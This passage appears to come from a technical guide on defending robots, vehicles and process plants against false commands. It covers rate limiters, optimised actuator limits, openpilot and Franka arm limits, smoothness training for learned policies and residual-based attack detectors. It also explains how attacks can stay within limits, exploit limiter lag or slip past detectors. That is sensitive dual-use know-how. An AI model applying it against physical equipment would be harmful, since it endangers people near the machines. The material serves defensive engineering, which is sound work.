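The limiter still removes the jolt, and it delays the movement. During a long attack, the joint is at most v/(2r), or 50 ms, behind where it would be without the limiter. This delay is useful if the detector is fast. If the detector cuts off the false command after 60 ms, the joint moves 0.036 rad in total, compared with 0.06 rad for a joint that starts and stops instantly. The delay helps very little if the detector needs half a second.

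Repeated pulses of a false command can also gradually bring the joint up to the full 1 rad/s. If the false command is present more than half of the time, a symmetric limiter lets the joint gain more speed during each pulse than it loses in the gap that follows.

### Different limits for starting and braking

The defender can reduce the distance by letting the joint brake faster than it accelerates. If acceleration is limited to 5 rad/s² and braking to 10 rad/s², the 20 ms pulse moves the joint 0.0015 rad and the 200 ms pulse moves it 0.15 rad. For longer pulses, the reduction stays at 0.05 rad. A repeated false command now builds up speed only if it is present more than two thirds of the time. However, genuine movements also take twice as long to reach full speed.

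The limiter has to apply the braking limit whenever the joint's speed falls, whichever way the joint is turning. If a command reverses the joint's direction, the limiter should use the braking limit until the speed reaches zero, then the starting limit as the joint speeds up the other way.

Fast braking helps only if stopping is safe. The gripper in the earlier example drops its 2 kg part if it accelerates upward at more than 2.2 m/s², and braking a downward movement is an upward acceleration. On the 600 m water pipe, closing the valve is more dangerous than opening it, so closing should take ten seconds or more, while opening can be faster. But if the tank is about to overflow, the operator wants the valve shut at once. No rate limit can meet both needs, but a relief valve on the pipe or an overflow on the tank can resolve the conflict.

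### Lag and aircraft oscillations

If a controller's error corrections arrive late enough, they push the plant in the direction it is already moving and increase the error.

A rate limiter's lag depends on the size of the command as well as its speed. Suppose a controller sends a velocity command that swings back and forth with amplitude A and angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second). The command's maximum rate of change is Aω. If the rate limit R is larger than that, the limiter leaves the command unchanged and adds no lag. If R is much smaller, the output can't follow the curve and becomes a zigzag of straight lines. The output then lags because it keeps rising after the command has started to fall, until the two meet.

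Engineers summarise this in a describing function, which compares the main swing of the output with the swing of the input. With K = R/(Aω), and K below about 0.54 so that the limiter is active all the time:

- gain: 4K/π
- lag: arccos(πK/2)

Suppose a joint's controller requests a velocity that oscillates four times a second with an amplitude of 1 rad/s, and the acceleration limit is 10 rad/s². Then ω is 25.1 rad/s, and K, the ratio of the acceleration limit to the peak requested acceleration, is 0.40. The gain is 0.51, so only about half of the requested correction arrives, and it lags by 51°, or 36 ms. At an amplitude of 2 rad/s, the gain falls to 0.25 and the lag grows to 72°. At 0.3 rad/s, the limiter is inactive. Because the limiter adds lag only when movements are large, a control loop can pass every test with small movements and still become unstable when it has to make a large one.

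Rate limits can contribute to aircraft crashes by delaying the response to a pilot's commands. A pilot who sees the nose rising pushes the stick forward, but if the control surfaces are already moving at their maximum rate, the response comes late. The pilot then pushes harder, which makes the lag worse, and the aircraft can begin to oscillate. Rate limiting contributed to such oscillations in the crashes of a prototype YF-22 fighter in 1992 and a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen over Stockholm in 1993. Saab later gave the Gripen limiters that compensate for lag, so that the output reverses soon after the input does, even if it hasn't caught up with the input.

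An attacker can also exploit the lag that a limiter introduces. Adding a large, fast oscillation to the command keeps the limiter at its limit, so genuine corrections sent through the same channel arrive weakened or late. The designer can avoid this by limiting the untrusted command separately, before adding the local controller's corrections.

The rest of the control system also needs to receive the limited command. Otherwise, a controller that sums past errors will keep adding to the sum while the limiter holds the machine back, and then overshoot. A state estimator that uses the requested command will predict movements that never happen and produce false alarms. In every cycle, Franka Robotics' arms report to the user the values they actually received and tracked, so both the controller and the estimator can use them. Policies trained to give smooth commands also help, because they activate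 the limiter less often.

### Calculating what the limits allow

For some plants, a defender can set command limits tight enough that no sequence of permitted commands leads to a dangerous state. The method starts from the reachable set, which is all the states that those commands can drive the plant into.

A plant with one state might follow x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), where x is the deviation and u is the command. If x starts at zero and every command stays between −M and M, the deviation can never exceed M/(1 − 0.9), or 10M. To keep it within 20 mm, the defender sets M to 2 mm.

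For an arm whose commands change its position, the 0.9 becomes 1, and the deviation grows without bound at any M above zero. A speed limit alone can't keep such an arm out of a forbidden area, so the arm also needs a position limit, or someone has to intervene in time. With M = 2 mm, the arm takes at least ten steps to move 20 mm.

In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) cautiously estimate how long a plant stays safe, with a chosen probability, while an attacker alters every command and reading without setting off the detector. Operators have to restore a trustworthy component within that time.

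Plants with several states and commands need an optimisation. Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, surround the reachable set with an ellipsoid, because the exact shape is too hard to compute, and look for the loosest limits that keep the ellipsoid out of danger. The plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with m commands, and command i may not exceed Lᵢ in size. W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/Lᵢ², and W₀ is the same matrix for the actuators' physical limits. The dangerous states are those with cᵢᵀx ≥ bᵢ, such as a tank level above the rim. The problem is then:

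- minimise the sum of the diagonal entries of W
- such that W ≥ W₀, so the new limits are no looser than the physical ones
- and cᵢᵀYcᵢ ≤ bᵢ²/m for every dangerous region
- and the matrix [ηY, 0, YAᵀ; 0, (1−η)W, Bᵀ; AY, B, Y] has no negative eigenvalue.

The unknowns are W and Y, a positive definite matrix that gives the ellipsoid its shape. The number η lies between 0 and 1, and the designer tries many values and keeps the best. The last condition ensures that V = xᵀY⁻¹x, a measure of how far the plant is from its operating point, obeys

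V(k+1) ≤ ηV(k) + (1−η) Σ uᵢ²/Lᵢ².

Each term of the sum is at most 1, so V never exceeds m if it starts at zero. The third condition keeps every state with V ≤ m away from the danger. Standard convex optimisation software solves the problem once, before the plant goes into service.

Their example has two states and two commands, with

A = [0.84, 0.23; −0.47, 0.12] and B = [0.07, 0.3; 0.23, 0.1],

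and the danger begins where 0.1x₁ + x₂ reaches 3. Their γ values are the squares of the limits, so anyone copying them has to take square roots first, as the table does.

| Limits | Command 1 | Command 2 | Worst value of 0.1x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 2.83 | 3.16 | 3.2 |
| Optimised | 2.75 | 2.27 | 2.6 |
| Same limit for both | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.6 |

The last column comes from a separate calculation that a defender can do in a spreadsheet. For a stable linear plant that starts at its operating point, the worst value of cᵀx is

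Σᵢ Lᵢ · Σₖ |cᵀAᵏbᵢ|,

where bᵢ is column i of B and k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. It adds up the most harmful choice for every past command. Here it shows that the optimised limits are stricter than necessary. Limits of 2.6 and 2.9 would also keep the value just below 3 and leave much more room for the second command. The optimisation is good for finding a safe starting point, and the sum can then show how far to relax it.

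### Tanks and vehicle platoons

In *DARIA* (2020), Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues applied the method to a simulated plant of four connected tanks and two pumps. The pumps accept 0 to 12 V and normally run at 8.6 and 3.2 V. When commands could use the full range, adding a constant bias to them made one tank overflow, and an optimised attack made two overflow. The new limits allow the first pump to deviate from its normal voltage by 1.48 V and the second by 1.65 V. If an attacker holds both pumps at the top of their new ranges, the water in the first tank rises about 7 cm in the linear model, with 8 cm to spare before it overflows.

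But the first pump now has to stay between 7.1 and 10.1 V, so operators can't use the same command to switch it off or to fill the plant gradually from empty. They need another way to start and stop it that an attacker can't reach. Giraldo and colleagues also warn that a linear model is valid only near the operating point and the plant may respond more slowly.

The second example is a platoon of four vehicles 2 m apart. Each vehicle keeps its distance with its own controller and adds an acceleration that it receives by radio. The attacker falsifies the radio signal to the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide.

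| Limit on the radio signal | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | The first vehicle brakes, the last accelerates, and the platoon crashes in 2 s |
| 2.3 m/s² | That attack fails, but an alternating one causes a crash in 8 s |
| 1.58 m/s² | No attack can cause a crash in the model |

A tester who tried only the obvious attack would have approved a limit of 2.3 m/s². The alternating attack works because each push is timed to add to the swing that the previous push started.

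In Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues' platoon example, with three vehicles 1 m apart, the safe limits are 0.17–0.22 m/s², down from 0.9–1.1 m/s². With the tighter limits, the vehicles avoid the crash but take longer to settle at the right speed. The guarantee covers only false signals that pass through the limited channel. The calculation treats each vehicle's own distance controller as part of the plant, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who deceives the vehicle's radar.

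All of these are simulations of simple models. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, 2023) uses a detailed formal model of a widely used security testbed to work towards the same kind of guarantee against arbitrary false commands.

### Filters designed for safety

A fixed limit treats slow and fast commands alike, although a plant may be sensitive to only some of them. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, replace the limit with a filter between the network and the actuators:

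- filter state: ẋ_f = A_f x_f + B_f u
- filtered command: u_f = C_f x_f + D_f u

An optimisation chooses the four matrices so that an ellipsoid containing the reachable states of the plant and filter together fits inside the safe set. It also limits the difference between the original and filtered commands at the frequency where that difference is greatest.

The idea is sensible, but the paper's example doesn't show that it works better than a fixed limit. In it, two actuators obey ẋ = −150x + 100u, with commands no larger than 2. An actuator that starts at zero can never exceed 2 × 100/150, or 1.33, and the safe set extends to 8, so the plant was safe without any filter. The ellipsoid crossed the safety boundary only because it was far too large, which a better choice of one search parameter would have corrected. The filter multiplies every command by about 0.46, however quickly the command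 changes, so it has much the same effect as halving the size limit.

If the ellipsoid stays clear of the dangerous states, the plant is safe, at least in the model. If it touches them, an attack may exist or the ellipsoid may just be loose. The sum above or a search for an actual attack can determine which.

### When no controller can win

An attacker often controls only part of the actuators' range, and an honest controller can use the rest to fight back. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, asked how large the attacker's share α has to be before no controller can guarantee to keep the plant within its bounds. They found that the guarantee is impossible if α exceeds

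- (1 + H(1−ρ))/2 for ρ below 1
- 1/(1+ρ) for ρ of 1 or more.

Here ρ is the factor by which the plant's least stable deviation grows or shrinks each step without correction. H is the permitted deviation divided by the largest change a full command can make in one step, both measured in the direction of that least stable deviation.

In the plant with ρ = 0.9 and a permitted deviation of 20 mm, full commands of 4 mm give H = 5 and a threshold of 0.75, so the attacker needs three quarters of the range to push the plant out of bounds. Full commands of 2 mm give H = 10 and a threshold of 1, so even an attacker with the whole range can't do so. The reachable set gives the same 2 mm limit.

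Unstable plants are easier to attack. If uncorrected, the lean of the humanoid described earlier grows by about 7% every 20 ms, so ρ is 1.07 and the threshold is 48% of the range. An attacker who controls half of the range can cancel every correction and wait for the robot to fall. In the most unstable of Trodden and colleagues' three examples, ρ is 2.47 and the threshold is 29%.

The formula assumes a linear plant whose least stable deviation grows or shrinks without oscillating, and an attacker who may see the controller's command before choosing the false one. An attacker whose share is below the threshold may also succeed. A designer can use the formula to rule out bad arrangements early. For example, a network command should have a much smaller range than the local controller that has to correct it.

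### The limits on a research arm

Besides the fixed limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk given earlier, the Franka Robotics specification for the Research 3 arm sets a velocity limit that shrinks as a joint approaches the end of its range:

v_max(q) = min(v₀, max(0, √(2d(q_max − q)) − s)).

The square root is the highest speed from which a joint braking at d can stop before passing q_max, and s is a safety margin. For the first joint, v₀ is 2.62 rad/s, d is 6 rad/s² and s is 0.66 rad/s. The joint may turn towards q_max at up to 1.8 rad/s when it is 0.5 rad away, and at up to 0.44 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad away. It may move away from q_max at full speed. Unlike a fixed limit, this check needs a correct position reading.

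Torque commands can change by at most 1,000 N·m per second, or 1 N·m per cycle. The heating attack described earlier, a vibration of 5 N·m at 100 Hz, needs a change of 3,100 N·m per second, so the arm would reject it. The largest vibration that passes at that frequency is 1.6 N·m, which produces about a tenth of the heat. But a steady ramp can reach the larger joints' full torque of 87 N·m in 87 ms.

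These limits protect the arm far better than they protect people. They allow the gripper to move at 3 m/s, about five times the speed that exceeded the chest impact limit in the earlier collision example. The specification also suggests lower joint speeds of 1 to 3 rad/s, and users can choose even lower ones. A site where people work near the arm needs limits based on the collision calculation and enforced by a safety-rated controller.

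The Franka arm aborts a motion that breaks a limit, whereas a limiter reduces the command to within the limit and lets the motion continue. An abort makes the problem visible, but attackers can use it to stop the work, as with Raven II. Franka Robotics notes that occasional lost packets can also trigger an abort, even if the original commands were within the limits.

### Steering limits in a car

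comma.ai's openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steers many production cars by sending torque commands to the power steering. A separate microcontroller checks every command on its way to the car and discards those that break the rules. In the 2024 version of the code for Toyota cars, the rules were as follows, in the car's own torque units:

| Rule | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
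| Largest torque | 1,500 | Caps the steering effort |
| Increase per message | 15 | Full torque takes 1 s at 100 messages a second |
| Decrease per message | 25 | Full release takes 0.6 s |
| Largest change in 250 ms | 450 | Caps the rate even if messages arrive faster |
| Lead over the measured motor torque | 350 | Limits how far commands can run ahead of the motor |

Torque may fall faster than it rises, because the driver should be able to take over quickly. The limit over 250 ms is needed because a limit per message limits the rate of change only if messages arrive at the expected frequency. An attacker who sends five times as many messages could otherwise get five times the rate of change, so a limiter has to use its own clock.

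The limits don't account for where the car's lane is, so a gentle torque in the wrong direction passes all five checks, and the system relies on the driver to notice and correct it. Limits on any machine have the same weakness, and attackers can design attacks that stay within them. Filters that take the machine's surroundings into account can catch some of these attacks.

### Putting the limiter out of the attacker's reach

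A limiter restricts only the commands that pass through it, so it has to come after every component that an attacker might control. The attacker must also not be able to change the limiter's settings.

Franka Robotics' arm receives commands over Ethernet from an external workstation, according to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*. The workstation runs libfranka, which contains a rate limiter that trims commands before sending them. A program can switch the limiter off with a single option, so it offers no protection against an attacker who controls the workstation. Franka Robotics describes the limiter as a safeguard against lost packets, recommends leaving it off when first testing a new control loop, and warns that it can make a jumpy signal unstable.

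The limiter in libfranka, the control library for Franka robot arms, may not be running. It was on by default from 2018, and an older edition of the manual still describes it that way, but it has been off by default since version 0.10.0 in September 2022. A later update to the arm's own software widened the permitted joint range to match the data sheet. Defenders should therefore test the limits on the actual machine and retest them after every update.

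| Place of the limiter | Covers false commands from | Fails if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Policy, altered images | Run code on the workstation |
| Robot's controller or PLC | Also the workstation and network | Change the controller's settings or program |
| Motor drive | Also the controller | Change the drive's settings |
| Pump size, valve gearing, mechanical stop | Everything upstream | Touch the equipment |

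Each limit in the table covers more attacks than the one above it but is harder to adjust. Giraldo and colleagues consider tightening the limits only when a detector reports an attack, which would avoid most of the sluggishness that tight limits cause. But they point out that attackers could target the software that changes the limits, and a missed detection would leave the wide limits in place. A safer compromise is to set a wide limit in hardware that nobody can change remotely and a narrower limit within it in software.

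The site can test the limiter at low speed with nobody nearby. An engineer uses the least trusted computer to send a command slightly above each limit, then sends the same small change repeatedly at several times the usual message rate, and records what reaches the motor. The engineer then tries to change the limits from that computer. If the excess commands or the new settings get through, the limiter is in the wrong place.

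## Training a policy to give smooth commands

A limiter's lag affects ordinary work less if the policy seldom commands abrupt movements, so developers can also train the policy to give smoother commands. This reduces wear on the gears, but it doesn't necessarily make the robot harder to attack.

### Why learned policies oscillate

If reinforcement learning rewards only task completion, a jerky success scores as high as a smooth one. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with an imitation policy that fitted a square nut on a peg in 37.3% of 150 simulated layouts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network that added corrections to the policy's commands. Success rose to 90.7%, but the gripper's mean jerk rose from 10.0 to 32.3 m/s³. They measured jerk only on successful runs, so the two figures cover different layouts, though that alone seems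 unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

Sensor noise adds to the problem. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rate at which a command changes as

da/dt = J · (ds/dt + dε/dt),

where s is the true state, ε is the noise in the readings, and the matrix J is the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much each command changes per unit of each reading. If a velocity command changes by 50 rad/s per radian of joint angle, a reading error of 0.01 rad shifts it by 0.5 rad/s, a jump that the Franka arm can't follow in one step at 50 commands a second.

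Training can also make a policy's commands jump. Many methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the future score of each possible command, and adjust the policy towards the command with the highest estimate. According to *POISE* (2026), an ordinary critic's estimates for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, peaked at several different commands, and the peaks were of similar height. Small changes in the state changed which peak was highest, so the command with the highest estimate jumped from step to step.

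A filter placed after the policy removes little of the jerk. Yu and colleagues averaged the last four commands, giving the newest the most weight. The best settings lowered mean jerk only from 32.3 to 27.5 m/s³ and left success almost unchanged. At those settings, the filter delays slow movements by 60 to 70 ms and preserves more than three quarters of the amplitude of a 2 Hz oscillation. An averaging filter also cannot choose between two sensible commands, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

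### Penalising differences between commands

The usual remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty.

The weight λ sets how much task performance may be lost for smoothness. The penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't slow the policy down on the robot.

CAPS, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two penalties. With π(s) for the command in state s, they are:

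- temporal: ‖π(s(t+1)) − π(s(t))‖²
- spatial: ‖π(s̃) − π(s(t))‖², where s̃ is s(t) plus random Gaussian noise.

A penalty on the squared change between consecutive commands is larger for one big change than for several small ones that add up to it. Reducing a command from 0.5 to 0 rad/s in a single step gives a penalty of 0.25, while spreading the change evenly over ten steps gives a total of 0.025. The penalty discourages jolts, but also hard braking when a hand is in the way.

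Grad-CAPS (2024) penalises changes in the successive differences, so a steady acceleration costs nothing. The table adds up the squares for three short sequences.

| Commands | Squared differences (CAPS) | Squared changes in the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Jitter: 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Jump: 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The temporal part of CAPS penalizes the ramp and the jitter equally. The full Grad-CAPS term also divides each change by roughly tanh(a(t+1) − a(t−1)), where a(t) is the command at step t. For jitter, commands two steps apart are nearly equal, so the divisor is close to zero and the penalty is very large.

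L2C2 (2022) restricts the spatial comparison to states near the robot's path:

s̃ = s(t) + u · (s(t+1) − s(t)), with u random between −1 and 1.

The original version draws a separate u for each reading, while a simplified version uses one u for all of them, which keeps s̃ on the line between successive states. Both let the policy behave differently further from those states.

The original L2C2 produced little smoothing in several tests. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026), its designer, Kobayashi, attributes this to three faults. The weight of each comparison depended on the largest u among the readings, which averages 0.96 with 27 readings, so nearly every comparison got close to the lowest weight. The measure of difference between two policies levelled off for very different commands, so training hardly corrected the worst jumps.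 The method also averaged over all states, so it spent effort on those where the policy was already smooth. The new version corrects all three faults and gives the worst cases priority. In a simulated walking task, raising the regularization weight made the motion smoother but reduced the score.

ASAP compares each command with a prediction. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, add an output p to the network that predicts the next command from the preceding state. The penalty is

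‖π(s(t)) − p(s(t−1))‖².

Several states could follow s(t−1), and p learns roughly the average command across them. The penalty pulls the actual command towards that average, so the method doesn't need invented neighbouring states. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS term.

### Bounding the network's sensitivity

Other methods limit the network itself. A Lipschitz bound K guarantees that

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

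Spectral normalisation rescales the network's layers so that the same bound on how sensitive its commands are to changes in its input applies in every state. LipsNet lets the bound vary with the state, but the robot has to calculate the sensitivity at every step. LipsNet++ and LCP penalise high sensitivity during training, which doesn't guarantee a bound in states that training never visited.

An enforced bound also limits how much an attacker can change the command by altering the input. With K = 5, altering a joint reading by 0.01 rad shifts a velocity command by at most 0.05 rad/s. The bound is much harder to apply to camera images. The earlier change of 8 brightness steps at every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a total size of about 12, so keeping the command within 0.1 requires a K of about 0.008. With that K, if an object covering 30 by 30 pixels moves elsewhere in the image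 and changes about 5,400 values by 0.3 each, the total change is 22 and the command can change by at most 0.18. A policy that insensitive to the attack would also respond weakly to the objects it has to handle.

### Temporal penalties alone, and the critic

Spatial penalties suppress useful responses as well as harmful ones, so Ahn and colleagues tried dropping them. Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal part of CAPS and raises its weight steadily from zero, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. They prove that the temporal penalty also has a limited spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both commands towards the next command, and therefore towards each other. On average, the squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the temporal penalty. The proof doesn't cover states that can't lead to the same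 next state, which may include many that an attacker could simulate with false readings.

On a physical Franka arm, a policy trained without a smoothness penalty held the gripper within 10 cm of the target for a second in 3 of 36 trials. The CAPS policy did so in 18 trials and the CATS policy in 26. All three had succeeded every time in simulation, so smoother commands can improve performance when a policy moves to real hardware. However, the test used only one trained policy per method, chosen for its results in simulation, and the best policy stayed within 5 cm in only 6 trials.

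*POISE* smooths the critic instead of the policy. Let u now be the change in the slope of the critic's estimate, with respect to the command, from one state to the next, and let B be how sharply the estimate curves around its peak. The preferred command then moves by about

B⁻¹u.

If the slope of the score changes by 0.2, the preferred command moves by 0.1 when the curvature is 2, but by 1.0 when the curvature is 0.2, because a flatter peak moves more easily. The penalty is based on uᵀB⁻¹u, where u is the change in slope and B is the curvature. This quantity is about twice the estimated score lost by keeping the old command.

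With TD3, a common training algorithm, the method reduced a measure of rapid oscillation by a factor of 5.9 on average over six simulated tasks. An earlier critic-based method reduced it by a factor of 2.2. The task score fell by 11% on Hopper and rose by 14% on a four-legged robot. All the tests used state readings rather than images and at most eight command dimensions, so they don't show that the method works for a VLA.

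### What smoothness costs

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for an 80 kg humanoid to copy recorded human movements in simulation. They measured the action rate, the average squared change between successive commands.

| Smoothing | Action rate | Difficult new motions tracked | Share of command variation at high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 0.54 | 91.8% | 0.9% |
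| None | 1.46 | 95.3% | 6.3% |
| CAPS | 0.85 | 93.3% | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 0.56 | 93.4% | 0.7% |

Grad-CAPS restored nearly all the smoothness and kept almost half of the gain in tracking. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the researchers also removed penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. The CAPS and Grad-CAPS rows are labeled as specialist policies, which elsewhere in the paper train on previously failed motions, although the text says all four used the same data. The baseline is the team's own version of a published method, adapted to a different robot. A later round of fine-tuning without the reward penalties raised the combined policy's action rate from 0.66 to 1.03, so a policy may lose smoothness gained in one training stage during the next.

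In Yu and colleagues' nut task, weak CAPS penalties gave 96.0% success and a mean jerk of 29.7 m/s³. Strong penalties lowered the jerk to 19.2 m/s³ but also lowered success to 73.3%, compared with 90.7% without CAPS. The strong setting raised the spatial weight 50-fold and the temporal weight tenfold, and doubled the noise used for the spatial comparison, so the result doesn't show which change lowered success. The spatial penalty is a likely cause, because Ahn and colleagues found that strong spatial penalties reduced performance more than strong temporal ones. Yu and colleagues' own method adjusts a compact internal summary of the observation instead of the commands. It reached 98.7% success at a jerk of 19.7 m/s³ with no smoothness penalty, so reducing jerk to about this level doesn't have to lower success so much.

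The methods' rankings depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Two papers describe training the same kind of policy for Hopper with PPO, another standard algorithm. Lower smoothness scores mean less rapid oscillation.

| Method | Return, Kwak and Hwang | Smoothness score | Return, Ahn and colleagues | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,658 | 1.16 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,440 | 0.47 |
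| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,704 | 1.50 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 3,309 | 0.58 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 2,780 | 0.44 |
| CATS | – | – | 3,002 | 0.22 |

Returns vary by hundreds of points between runs, so most differences in return are inconclusive. Each paper's own method has the best smoothness score. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for their experiment but used settings from the ASAP paper for the other methods. Kwak and Hwang also co-wrote the CATS paper. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP reduced oscillation in both sets of tests, but the margins between them are much less certain.

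### Training against disturbed commands

Developers can also train a policy to cope when the plant receives the wrong command. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train the policy against an adversary that tries to lower its score. The adversary's share is α, and it acts in one of two ways:

- replacement: the plant receives the policy's command a with probability 1 − α, and the adversary's command b with probability α
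- addition: the plant always receives (1 − α)a + αb.

Suppose the policy commands 0.5, the adversary commands −1, and α = 0.1. If the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability α, the plant receives 0.5 about 90% of the time and −1 the rest of the time, which resembles occasional abrupt commands. If the two commands are instead added with weights 1 − α and α, the plant receives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35 at every step, which resembles a persistent push. In simulated control tasks, training against such an adversary made policies more robust and also improved their performance when there were no disturbances.

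Neither version prepares the policy for every false command. At α = 0.1, replacement produces five adversarial commands in a row in only one of every 100,000 sequences of five, so training almost never includes a sustained attack. Addition does include sustained attacks, but only up to the adversary's chosen share. It divides the command range as Trodden and colleagues analysed, so their thresholds apply to the plants they cover. For the humanoid's fall, training cannot guarantee balance once the adversary's share exceeds 48%. Both versions give the policy true readings, so neither prepares it for false sensor readings or altered images.

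### Why a smooth policy may still be easy to attack

Smooth commands in normal operation require low sensitivity only in the directions in which the readings normally change. Suppose a policy computes

command = 0.5·x₁ + 20·x₂,

and x₂ stays at zero in every normal run. The commands are perfectly smooth, and a temporal penalty has nothing to correct. An attacker who shifts x₂ by 0.05 changes the command by 1.0.

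Tests with random noise don't rule this out either, because random errors partly cancel across readings, as they do across time steps. Suppose a command depends on 100 readings, with a sensitivity of 0.1 to each, and every reading is off by 0.01. If the signs of the errors are random, the command typically changes by 0.01, but an attacker who chooses the signs can change it by 0.1. The ratio of the attacker's change to the random one is 10 here, and it can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, which is 388 for the camera image above.

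The robustness results for these methods come mainly from tests with random noise. Ahn and colleagues added uniform noise to the readings and averaged the effect over ten draws, while Kobayashi and Yamanaka used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. *POISE* adds tests in which each command lasts four steps or the readings arrive one step late. None of these tests uses a perturbation chosen to mislead the policy. An older method, SR²L (2020), searches for harmful nearby states during training, but this doesn't guarantee resistance to a stronger search.

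Kobayashi and Yamanaka also filmed a physical four-legged robot receiving sudden sideways speed commands. The robot fell without their penalty and stayed upright with it. This suggests the penalty might help against attacks that abruptly change a set point, but the robot received legitimate commands from a fixed test sequence, and the evidence for this extreme case is a video.

Smoothness does not protect against slow drift either, because penalties that compare successive commands are very small for slow movement. At 50 commands a second, a sway of 0.1 rad at 0.5 Hz has a mean squared change of 0.00002 rad² per step, while a jitter of only 0.01 rad that reverses at every step has a mean squared change of 0.0004 rad². Jiang and colleagues saw a slow sway in some motions, and raising the CAPS or Grad-CAPS weight did not remove it.

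### Choosing the penalty weight

1. Train at least five policies without a penalty, from different random starts. Record task success, safety violations, jerk and the largest step change.
2. Decide how much task success the site can afford to lose, and allow no increase in safety violations. Ahn and colleagues choose the smoothest setting whose average return is above the lower end of the unpenalised policy's 95% confidence interval. With few runs this can be too generous, since on Hopper with PPO it would accept a 26% loss.
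3. Start with a temporal or Grad-CAPS penalty. Try weights a factor of ten apart, then closer together around the best one, and raise the weight gradually during training. Add a spatial penalty only if the commands still react too strongly to noise.
4. Choose the weight on different layouts from those used in the final test. *POISE* reports an 11% lower return on Hopper with a weight chosen on the test runs. One weight for all tasks, chosen on separate runs, gave a 26% lower return, although sharing the weight may explain part of that difference.
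5. Give the chosen policy a sudden but legitimate reason to stop, and compare its reaction time with the time to harm calculated for the machine.
6. Run the same attacks on the policies with and without the penalty, searching afresh for the worst perturbation of each policy. Repeat the measurements after any fine-tuning.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Commands flicker while the robot should be still | Weight too low |
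| A tenfold higher weight changes almost nothing | Faulty or saturated penalty |
| Slow movements succeed but fast ones fail | Weight too high |
| The robot starts braking late | Weight too high, or a delay elsewhere in the loop |
| Some training runs never learn the task | Weight too high too early |
| The robot sways slowly | A problem that a higher weight may not fix |

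## Detecting commands that do not fit the motion

Limits and smoothness training act only on the command, but a detector can also check how the system responds. If a controller has held a valve open for a minute and the liquid level hasn't risen, something between the controller and the sensor is broken or under attack, even if every command was small and smooth.

### From a command to an alarm

The detector uses a model of the plant, such as the matrices A, B and C introduced earlier. At each time step it makes four calculations:

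1. Predict the reading from the state estimate: ŷ(k) = C x̂(k).
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual: r(k) = ỹ(k) − ŷ(k).
3. Test whether the residual, alone or together with earlier ones, is too large.
4. Update the estimate for the next step: x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k).

The gain L sets how far each reading moves the estimate. In the tank example, a valve at 60% raises the level by 1 mm a second, so from 1.400 m the model predicts 1.401 m one second later. If the sensor then reads 1.398 m, the residual is −3 mm. With L = 0.2, the estimate moves 0.6 mm towards the reading.

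The simplest test raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ. When there are several sensors, a chi-squared test combines their residuals into one number,

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k),

where the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the residuals normally vary and how far they vary together. Suppose two sensors each have a typical error of 1 mm, and the errors usually go the same way, with a correlation of 0.8. If both read 2 mm high, z is 4.4. If one reads 2 mm high and the other 2 mm low, z is 40. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For two sensors, a threshold of 27.6 gives one false alarm per million tests, so only the second pair of readings triggers it.

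A cumulative sum adds up residuals over time:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b).

The allowance b is a little larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the sum keeps returning to zero when the residuals are only noise. When S exceeds a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm and resets S. The table shows the results of both tests on one series of residuals, with τ = 3 mm, b = 1 mm and h = 3 mm.

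| Step | Residual (mm) | Single threshold | Cumulative sum (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | Alarm | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | – | 1.8 |
| 4 | −0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | – | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.7 | – | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | – | 2.0 |
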